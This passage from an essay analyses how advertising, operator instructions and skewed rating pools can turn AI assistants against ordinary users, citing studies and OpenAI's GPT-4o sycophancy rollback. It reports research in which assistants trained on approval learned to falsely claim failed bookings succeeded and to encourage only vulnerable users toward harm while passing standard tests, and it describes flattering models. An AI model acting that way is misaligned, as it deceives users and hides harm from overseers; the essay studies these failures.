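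or nothing if this is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, *δ* is 0.6, *λ* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.15. A user with a *θ* of 0.4 would get nothing without ads. With ads, she gets a quality of 0.12, which the ads reduce to 0.048. Users with a *θ* between 0.25 and about 0.67 are better off with ads, and those with a higher *θ* are worse off.

The losers include the top 15 percent of users, who see no ads. Their plan is as good as before, but the plans just below it are worse, so they have less reason to switch down and the developer can charge them more. The user who values quality most pays about 5 percent more for the same service. In this example, users as a whole lose more than they gain, although Ji and colleagues show that the developer's extra profit exceeds their net loss.

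A regulator might respond by capping the amount of advertising. If the developer left its plans alone, users who see ads would gain. But it will spend less on users who bring in less. In a second example, *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.18. The formulas give the following results for a user with a *θ* of 0.2:

| Cap on advertising | Quality supplied | Quality left after ads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.044 |
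| 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The moderate cap helps her because, although the service is somewhat worse, the ads spoil less of it. Under the stricter cap she gets no service, because ads no longer bring in enough to make serving her profitable.

Users' combined net benefit in this example is 0.049 with a cap of 0.78, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.032 with no cap. A moderate cap is therefore best for users overall, and even a ban is better than no cap. But in the first example, even a slight cap would reduce their combined benefit.

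Nobody knows which example is closer to reality, because Ji and colleagues did not estimate *δ* or *λ* from data. A competitor might also stop the developer from raising its top-tier prices. The most important limitation for the question of capture is that users in the model know how good each plan is. A user who doesn't realize that ads have skewed an answer has no reason to switch to a better plan.

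### Reasons to expect restraint

The threat of losing users to a rival is probably the strongest restraint on developers, but it works only for things users notice. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that wove product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Even when the chatbot disclosed the ads, 49 percent of participants did not notice any. When it didn't disclose them, participants found its answers more credible and helpful than answers without ads. If people react the same way outside experiments, competition could reward a developer for hiding its ads. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of the answers, so this warning applies to a different design.

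Developers also have a commercial reason to protect users' trust. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the same ad to different places in the same answer, across 258 conversations. People tended to prefer placements where the ad was less visible, and labelling the ad shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. These results favour OpenAI's present design. But advertisers pay for visibility, and OpenAI needs much more of their money. The Daily Upside reports that in April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. To reach that, its ad revenue over the last four months of the year would have had to average more than six times its August rate.

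OpenAI has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users in ChatGPT. It has also launched dots, an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things for the user. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* points out that a place in such an assistant's recommendations becomes more valuable to advertisers as the assistant gets better at anticipating what people need. Selling those places could destroy the trust that makes them valuable, but a developer under pressure to meet a revenue target might take the risk.

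Evidence that ChatGPT is bad at selling offers a different kind of reassurance. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) searched ChatGPT-family models' first replies in 56 conversations where the user clearly wanted to buy something. Recommendation phrases appeared in 24 of the replies, and phrases like "add to cart" appeared in none. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, and the study did not measure sales. Tannenbaum also works for a company with a commercial interest in AI sales agents.

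Walmart's experience is better evidence. It offered about 200,000 products for purchase inside ChatGPT. Shoppers there were only about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, according to Albu (2026) in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. By March 2026 OpenAI was pulling back from handling purchases itself.

This is only mildly reassuring, because an assistant can steer a user without completing a sale. In the tests with sponsored flights, models favoured the sponsor just by recommending its flight. Weak sales may also make the problem worse, since OpenAI had hoped to earn commissions on purchases and must now find the money elsewhere.

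### Evidence that answers favour payers

There is little public evidence on whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. The one audit that Pouryousef and colleagues knew of confirmed that ads appear below the answer, but that does not show whether the answer would have been different had the advertiser not been a customer. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, but it gave no figures, and trust would be a poor measure of bias users cannot see.

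The most suggestive evidence concerns ChatGPT's shopping results. OpenAI took no commission on sales when it introduced them in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search*. An earlier version of its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* said OpenAI's partnerships did not influence the results. In November 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* noted that OpenAI had removed this assurance. The page still says the results are not ads.

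AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* suggests that OpenAI may be making room for paid partnerships to affect its recommendations, but calls this the cynical view. OpenAI might have just wanted a more accurate description. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reports that more of ChatGPT's product picks now come from sources connected to product feeds, the lists of goods and prices that merchants supply. These lists are likely to be more up to date than ordinary web pages, so the change could help shoppers as well as merchants.

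The idea that paying OpenAI improves a company's chances of a recommendation is still only an inference from incentives. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the chance that an assistant recommends a product with the influence and the chance without it. OpenAI could measure this directly by running the same conversations both ways. Outsiders could estimate it more roughly by tracking how often ChatGPT recommends brands before and after they start buying ads, compared with similar brands that never do. They would need many brands, because companies often start advertising just when they have a new product that deserves a recommendation anyway.

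## Whose feedback trains an AI assistant

People who never pay a developer can shape its models by rating the models' answers. Preference training adjusts a model toward answers that people, or models imitating them, rate highly. The feedback pool is the group of people whose ratings, votes or clicks are used in this training. It is usually much smaller than the public that uses the assistant.

### From ratings to behaviour

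The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first collects comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. It then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score and uses the scores to predict people's choices. In the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

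*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73 percent. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that this formula assumes all raters share the same preferences. When they don't, the scores mostly reflect the preferences of whoever rated the most.

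Suppose programmers are 10 percent of an assistant's users but supply 60 percent of the ratings. Ninety percent of them prefer terse answers, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. Only 36 percent of all users prefer terse answers, but in the ratings terse answers win

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66 percent

of comparisons. The reward model therefore gives terse answers a lead of about 0.66. If every user had supplied one rating, longer answers would have led by about 0.58. The average programmer has as much influence as 13.5 other users.

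Training can then turn a majority of ratings into nearly uniform behaviour. Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of a terse answer by *e*<sup>0.66/*β*</sup>, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant was originally terse half the time, a *β* of 1 makes it terse 66 percent of the time, but a *β* of 0.1 makes it terse about 99.9 percent of the time. With the weaker penalty, most users would almost never get the longer answers they wanted.

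The programmers did nothing wrong by rating honestly, but they rated more often than others, which made the pool of ratings unrepresentative. Even a representative pool can mislead a developer if people reward answers that please them over answers that help them. Some raters may also rate strategically, giving whatever ratings will push the assistant in the direction they want. Only strategic rating closely resembles lobbying, because capture has to be deliberate.

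### Whose opinions paid raters pass on

Much of the feedback comes from people who rate answers for a living. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they usually work through crowdwork platforms or contractors, and that shared working conditions could push many of them toward the same mistakes. Hiring more raters does little to reduce shared mistakes. If any two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.05, averaging scores from 1,000 raters would be about as accurate as averaging scores from 20 independent ones.

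Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine early models with the American public. They scored how closely each model's answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys matched those of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means that the model's answers are distributed exactly as the group's are. Suppose a question has four answers, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chose the second would score 0.67, and one that always chose the last would score 0.

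The table compares an OpenAI model trained only on internet text, davinci, with a later one that OpenAI also tuned with human feedback, text-davinci-003.

| | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

In this study, the tuned model matched all of these groups less well, though the match with liberals and richer people fell the least. The study therefore doesn't show that feedback made models more liberal, as people often claim. One reason for the worse match is that the tuned model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a higher rate than even among Democrats. A weak penalty produces the same kind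 of exaggeration in the example of the programmers.

The tuned OpenAI models best matched the views of groups resembling the crowdworkers OpenAI had described for an earlier model, InstructGPT. Those workers were mostly young and had college degrees. Almost none were 65 or older, and all nine models matched the views of older people poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models. Vendors also described their models incompletely, so feedback may not be the only difference between the two models in the table. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, matched nearly the same groups as untuned models did.

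*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) finds that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some groups over others. But how well they match people's opinions overall varies more from model to model than from group to group.

Who the raters are may also matter less for some questions than for others. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged how someone should act in a range of situations, and their inclinations hardly varied with nationality, age or gender. The study used these judgments to test models, not to train them.

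A more basic worry is that some ratings express no real preference, which would be a problem even if the raters were a perfect cross-section of the public. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

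Developers also pay specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to judge answers that most people can't. A pool of doctors is deliberately unrepresentative of the public, which is appropriate for judging answers about drug interactions. But doctors may not be the best judges of whether a frightened patient will understand an answer. Developers also choose which specialists to hire, and they have a financial reason to start with the fields where their business customers work.

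### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

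A small change in how training signals are weighted can make a flattering answer beat a candid one. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, and users rate the flattering answer 3 points higher. The candid answer wins by 0.2 points if user ratings count for 20 percent of the total, but the flattering answer wins by the same margin if they count for 30 percent.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

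OpenAI's account of its own mistake gives no figures for how much each change contributed, but it describes an unusually clear case of feedback that rewards pleasing users. Recruiting more typical users for the trial would probably not have helped, because the problem was that users liked the model. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

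### How much raters reward agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used three public datasets to measure how much raters favored answers that agreed with the user. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed. Their measure was the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

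Crowdworkers rating for Anthropic favoured agreement with users by 10.6 percentage points, and volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, did so by 8.6 points. The preference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset intended to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred disagreement. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so differences between raters may not fully explain these results. Still, the results suggest that a developer can reduce the reward for flattery by changing whom it asks and how.

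Most sycophancy may not come from human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 points in those. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn from examples of good answers. For example, on a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, OLMo 3 scored 53 percent before that stage, 84 percent after it and 88 percent after preference training.

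Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame for sycophancy than the public's taste for flattery. They add that developers tend to benefit when a sycophantic model keeps people using it. But the two explanations overlap, because OpenAI says its example answers come from people or existing models, and an existing model may have learned to flatter from earlier ratings. The study also covers published datasets, not live ratings from an assistant's own users, which OpenAI had added. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier evidence, in which one team found sycophancy in models that had received no feedback but a later check on OpenAI's models did not.

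AI graders that stand in for human raters can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. A small model trained by graders that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained by graders that de-emphasized them. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

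### Learning which users to manipulate

An assistant trained on its users' approval can learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with small models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had another model play the users and approve or disapprove of each answer, and they repeatedly retrained the assistant on the results.

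In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, users talked about temptations such as drug use. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few, whom the researchers had written as gullible or dependent on the assistant, approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while it behaved properly with everyone else.

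A developer watching average approval could easily miss this. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users approve of good advice, while vulnerable users approve of it 40 percent of the time and of encouragement 90 percent of the time. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice earns 79.2 percent approval. Giving the vulnerable users encouragement instead raises approval to 80.2 percent, which would look like a small improvement.

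Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch the harmful behaviour either. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. But the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

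The study's main weakness is its simulated users, because the researchers decided what those users would approve of. The models are also old. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and others, in which training on raters' feedback taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

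Assistants now often have information about the person they are talking to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Part of this increase may have little to do with the particular user, because a conversation with somebody else also raised inappropriate agreement. The experiment doesn't show that training on user ratings was the cause, and the effect is much milder than the manipulation Williams and colleagues produced.

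The vulnerable users in these experiments are a small group with a large effect on the assistant's behaviour, but that behaviour harms them. Unlike sugar growers, who wanted the policy they got, people who sign up for advice aren't asking for an assistant that exploits their gullibility.

### Chatbot Arena and its voters

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. A high rank brings publicity, so a developer has far more at stake in the votes than any voter does.

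*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests involving 243 models. Most of the team work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 models in early 2025. The team found no private tests by academic labs. The paper's conference version no longer names Meta but adds that one of the developer's 27 versions entered the public leaderboard in second place.

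Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The larger developers also got more data. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data from the site and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To measure the effect of this data, the team trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the leaderboard. The model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, rose from 23.5 percent with no leaderboard data to 49.9 percent when leaderboard data made up 70 percent of the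 training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), disputed much of this. It replied that:

- Any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and Cohere had itself tested nine models before release in 2025.
- The two identical models' scores were within the margin of error.
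- An AI judge had decided the ArenaHard contests, so they say nothing certain about human votes.
- The site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.
- Testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would raise a score by only about 11 points, and even that would disappear as new votes came in.

Arena is right about the margin of error, and its estimate of the effect of luck is plausible. By a rough calculation, the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above the average. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena also objects that the simulations depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ.

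If the versions really differ, private testing lets a developer find the one that voters like best. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model, but the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for everyone else. According to Singh and colleagues, these voters lean toward software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The developers didn't need to falsify votes because they had more chances than others to learn what this unrepresentative group liked, and the group had shown a marked preference for agreement.

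Arena said it would state more clearly that all developers may test privately, and would mark some scores as provisional until new votes came in. In its *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, LMArena also promises a public log of changes to the scoring method.

### Ratings as a form of lobbying

A rater who cares about the result can move it closer to what he wants by exaggerating. Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how cautious an assistant should be, and the developer uses the average. Four of them want a 4 and say so. The fifth wants a 5. If he says 5, the average is 4.2, but if he says 9, the average is 5.

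A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless, though one person among thousands would normally have little effect. Some ways of combining ratings resist exaggeration better than averaging does.

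Leaderboards are vulnerable because the top models have such similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports earlier research in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, were enough to change the top rankings significantly. It also finds that removing the right 0.003 percent of genuine votes can change them. An organized group could therefore change the rankings, though these results don't show that any group has done so.

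An organized group would also have an advantage over ordinary users, for the reasons Olson gave. A hotel chain that wanted the assistant to recommend its rooms more often could pay people to give those recommendations a thumbs-up, without having to persuade anyone. When the OCC received critical letters about a proposed bank rule, its officials could read the arguments and reject them, but a reward model is fitted to thumbs-up ratings alone, without the raters' reasons.

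A developer can limit this influence by giving user ratings little weight or by looking for suspicious patterns. But if a trade association got its members to supply 60 percent of an assistant's ratings, the data could look the same as data from programmers who enjoyed rating answers. Showing capture would require evidence that the members had coordinated, and the developer holds the account records that might reveal it.

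## Keeping AI assistants loyal to scattered users

Operators can steer an AI assistant through the instructions they give it, paying customers through the income they provide to its developer, and organized groups by filling the feedback pool with their own ratings. Each proposed remedy blocks some of these routes and leaves others open. Most of the remedies have not been tested outside a dataset, a simulation or a mathematical proof.

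### Rules that operators cannot switch off

Developers' published rules forbid operators from turning an assistant against its users, whatever the system prompt says. Such rules are easy to write, but they protect users only if the model follows them.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested whether models follow published rules. They extracted 1,003 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and nine other documents, mostly laws and financial regulations, and kept the 397 that an assistant could obey or break in a single response. For each of these, they wrote a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a prompt that pressed the model to break the rule. Another model judged the answers.

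GPT-4o failed 70.7 percent of the hard constraints that applied to it in OpenAI's document, while two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 percent of those in Anthropic's. The gap is weak evidence about the two companies, because one document may be harder to obey than the other and GPT-4o is an old model. After allowing for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer could not show that models follow their own developer's rules any better than other models do. The study also left out 88 rules, which models probably obey best, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited material.

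The rules in this test cover every kind of behaviour, so the results don't show how well models follow the specific rules that protect users from operators. In the more relevant experiments with sponsored flights, the models favoured sponsors in what they recommended and left out, but didn't lie about prices. A ban on lying and serious harm therefore still lets an operator steer customers by choosing what the assistant mentions.

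A developer could narrow this gap with a more specific rule, such as requiring an assistant to always disclose a paid recommendation. Anyone who reads the answer can check whether the model followed the rule. A general instruction to serve the customer is harder to check and can backfire. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight more often when given such an instruction.

Even a specific rule will sometimes fail. If it holds in 99 conversations out of 100, an operator with 100,000 customers still gets 1,000 failures. Operators can also try different wordings of the system prompt until they find one that gets past the rule.

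### Giving every user the same weight

The most direct way to fix an unrepresentative feedback pool is to stop relying on volunteers. A developer can choose users at random, ask each to rate the same number of answers and pay them for their time. A trade association whose members now rate answers all day would then supply no more than its share of the ratings. But the developer would have to pay for ratings it now gets free, and users who decline may differ from those who accept.

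A cheaper method is to keep the volunteers but weight their ratings. The programmers make up 10 percent of an assistant's users but supply 60 percent of its ratings, so each of their ratings would count as one sixth of a rating and everyone else's as 2.25. Terse answers would then win 36 percent of comparisons instead of 66 percent, which matches what users as a whole prefer.

Weighting makes the result less precise. If *w* is the weight on each rating, the weighted ratings are worth about as much as

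(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

unweighted ones. In this example, 1,000 ratings are worth about 490, because the result now depends mostly on the 400 that came from people who aren't programmers. The developer also has to know who is a programmer, and it has to decide which differences between users matter. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that developers who ignore such questions are still assigning weights, because whoever enters the labelling pool gets the influence.

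Weighting raters by occupation or age would not catch a hotel chain that pays people who seem like ordinary users to rate its rooms highly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes testing the raters themselves. The developer sometimes shows a user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker one. This should catch people who click at random. But a paid rater could pass by voting honestly on everything except hotels, and someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's simpler answers would lose influence.

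### Medians and averages

Equal weights don't stop people from exaggerating. Of the five people rating how cautious an assistant should be, four want a 4, and the fifth can raise the average by overstating his view. If the developer instead used the median, the middle rating when all five are in order, the result would be 4 whatever the fifth person said. Someone who wants more than the median gains nothing by asking for even more, and asking for less can only move the result further from what he wants.

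One drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far the result is from what the losing side wants. If three people want a 4 and the other two want a 10, perhaps because careless answers about medication could hurt those two, the median is 4 and the average is 6.4.

A group that makes up most of the rating pool can set the median by itself. If six of ten raters belong to a trade association and want a 9, while the other four want a 4, the average is 7 but the median is 9. A developer that adopted the median without first correcting its sample could make this kind of capture easier.

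### The price of making lies pointless

Raters have more room to mislead because assistants differ in many ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two raters and two possible answers. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, a method that maximizes their total benefit picks A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike a quality that the second one values and she is indifferent to. The method then calculates that A is worth nothing to her and picks B. She gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

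A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying like this. The paper proves that with *k* raters, a fully strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that the method must either always follow one particular rater's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

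The paper's own proposal accepts a small incentive to lie in return for a much better result. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the answers, and then chooses cautiously, because the estimates could be wrong. If there are *d* features and each rater makes *n* comparisons, the most that a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*n*).

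Four times as many comparisons from each person would therefore halve the temptation. The limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible one has two parts, which are roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*).

The first part shrinks as the number of raters increases, but the second grows. A developer who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part steady.

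These guarantees also require the developer to be able to adjust each feature of the assistant's behaviour independently. That is doubtful for real assistants, whose answers can't easily become more thorough without becoming longer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices to estimate the losses from a different strategyproof method. For each question, the method picks a person at random and gives the answer she would want. Lying is pointless because a person's stated preferences matter only when she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. A developer wouldn't have to hold a lottery for every question, since a single model can be trained to produce the same results on average.

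The researchers fitted a simple model of each participant's preferences and compared the lottery with the choices that would have given participants the greatest total benefit.

| Subject of the choices | Benefit lost under the lottery |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which AI answer is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive surplus food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

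The losses were much smaller than the worst case, and they were largest where participants were most evenly divided. But giving up a quarter of the benefit of an assistant's answers to get honest ratings is hard to justify unless many raters would otherwise lie. That figure is also approximate, because it comes from 2,387 raters and a model of their preferences that used only 15 features and predicted about three quarters of their choices.

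The lottery does worst when a small group cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 90 users would each gain $1 from one behaviour and 10 users would each gain $20 from the opposite one. The second behaviour is worth $200 in total, but the lottery chooses it only one time in ten, so the expected benefit is

0.9 × $90 + 0.1 × $200 = $101.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also argue that ordinary preference training becomes strategyproof if every rater is perfectly consistent. This is compatible with the earlier result, which applies to methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and so reward overstatement. Ordinary training instead pools everyone's choices between pairs of answers.

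Real raters are not perfectly consistent, which gives them room to answer strategically. Someone who slightly prefers terse answers might choose them 55 percent of the time. If she chose them every time, her answers would be 50 points from an even split instead of 5, giving her ten times the pull on the pooled result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports earlier work showing that raters can gain by misreporting under ordinary pooling. The defences it lists include voting rules that are harder to manipulate and questions that ask raters for more than a choice between two answers.

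A developer might also want to protect people who lose out when the assistant maximizes total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found in the data about AI answers that ordinary training, the lottery and even the choices with the greatest total benefit all left some raters worse off than if the assistant had chosen at random. They propose guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The average benefit drops as the minimum rises, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. A minimum would help the two people worried about medication, but it would also give every rater a reason to claim that he was being harmed.

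### Principles written by the public

Developers can rely less on ratings by training a model on written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and grades answers according to a document that sets out how it should behave. A hotel chain can't change this document by paying people to click thumbs-up. It would have to influence the people who write the principles, so how well the method protects users depends heavily on who those people are.

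In 2023 Anthropic took part in Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard set. The two sets overlapped by roughly 50 percent, so they also diverged by about half, as Abiri (2026) observes in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*. If so, even a company's well-meaning staff are a poor substitute for asking the public.

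*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Majority rule helps against a small, well-organized interest, which would have trouble outvoting everyone else, but it is less helpful to a small group with no organization. Most participants have never used a screen reader, for example, and might not vote for a principle that matters a great deal to blind users.

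Some of the project's successors come from outside the large companies. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model based on the Public AI constitution, which anyone can help write and may freely modify. It stresses that getting a model to conform to the constitution "remains an aspiration rather than a solved problem".

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for national AI models, using Denmark as its example. Citizens suggest changes, a committee deliberates, and the model's constitution marks each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the constitution includes the minority's version beside the majority's and records who proposed it and why. The committee drafts both versions so that the minority's isn't badly written.

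This record could make capture easier to detect. If consumers' proposals were the minority version in revision after revision, an auditor could see the pattern and ask why. The auditor couldn't see it in a document that contained only the winning proposals.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated the procedure and found that the constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith. But they assumed that 75 percent of the committee's members acted in good faith. Six bad-faith members on a committee of 20 would break this assumption, and an organized group would probably find it easier to win over six people than half a country. Beltoft and colleagues concede that whoever designs the process and selects the participants makes choices that nobody has authorized democratically.

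A public constitution is also of little use if developers can ignore it. According to the survey, AI companies don't seem to have strong incentives to share control of their models. Abiri suggests going beyond consultation. Public bodies would interpret the principles in particular cases, and laws would require developers to train their models accordingly.

### Duties of loyalty

The law expects fiduciaries, such as lawyers, doctors and trustees, to put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational assistants should meet the same standard, because companies design them to seem attentive and knowledgeable and users trust them as a result. An assistant can't be sued for disloyalty, so the duty would fall on the companies that build and deploy it. Unlike a limit on system prompts, this duty would forbid developers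 from putting their own financial interests ahead of users' interests.

Erickson relies heavily on disclosure. If payday lenders had funded a platform, its assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. If the conflict was serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer. Disclosure is easy to provide, but many people miss it, as about half of the participants did in Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

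*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) argues for changing how developers make decisions. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own business breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under such a conflict. Likewise, a developer is disloyal if it lets its interest in keeping users engaged shape the assistant, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It must eliminate the conflict if it can, neutralize it if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

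To neutralize a conflict of interest, a developer could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves, let outsiders review its training, and record the reasons for decisions that affect users. Lange admits that this is harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives. A developer that trains its model to increase engagement has built the conflict into the model.

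Training on evidence that users benefited creates no such conflict, because loyalty requires it. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for that evidence, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when a developer knows that the measure is misleading but keeps using it because a correction would reduce engagement. On this view, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update looks more like carelessness than disloyalty, since the company began withdrawing the update within days.

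Developers would owe users more than loyalty:

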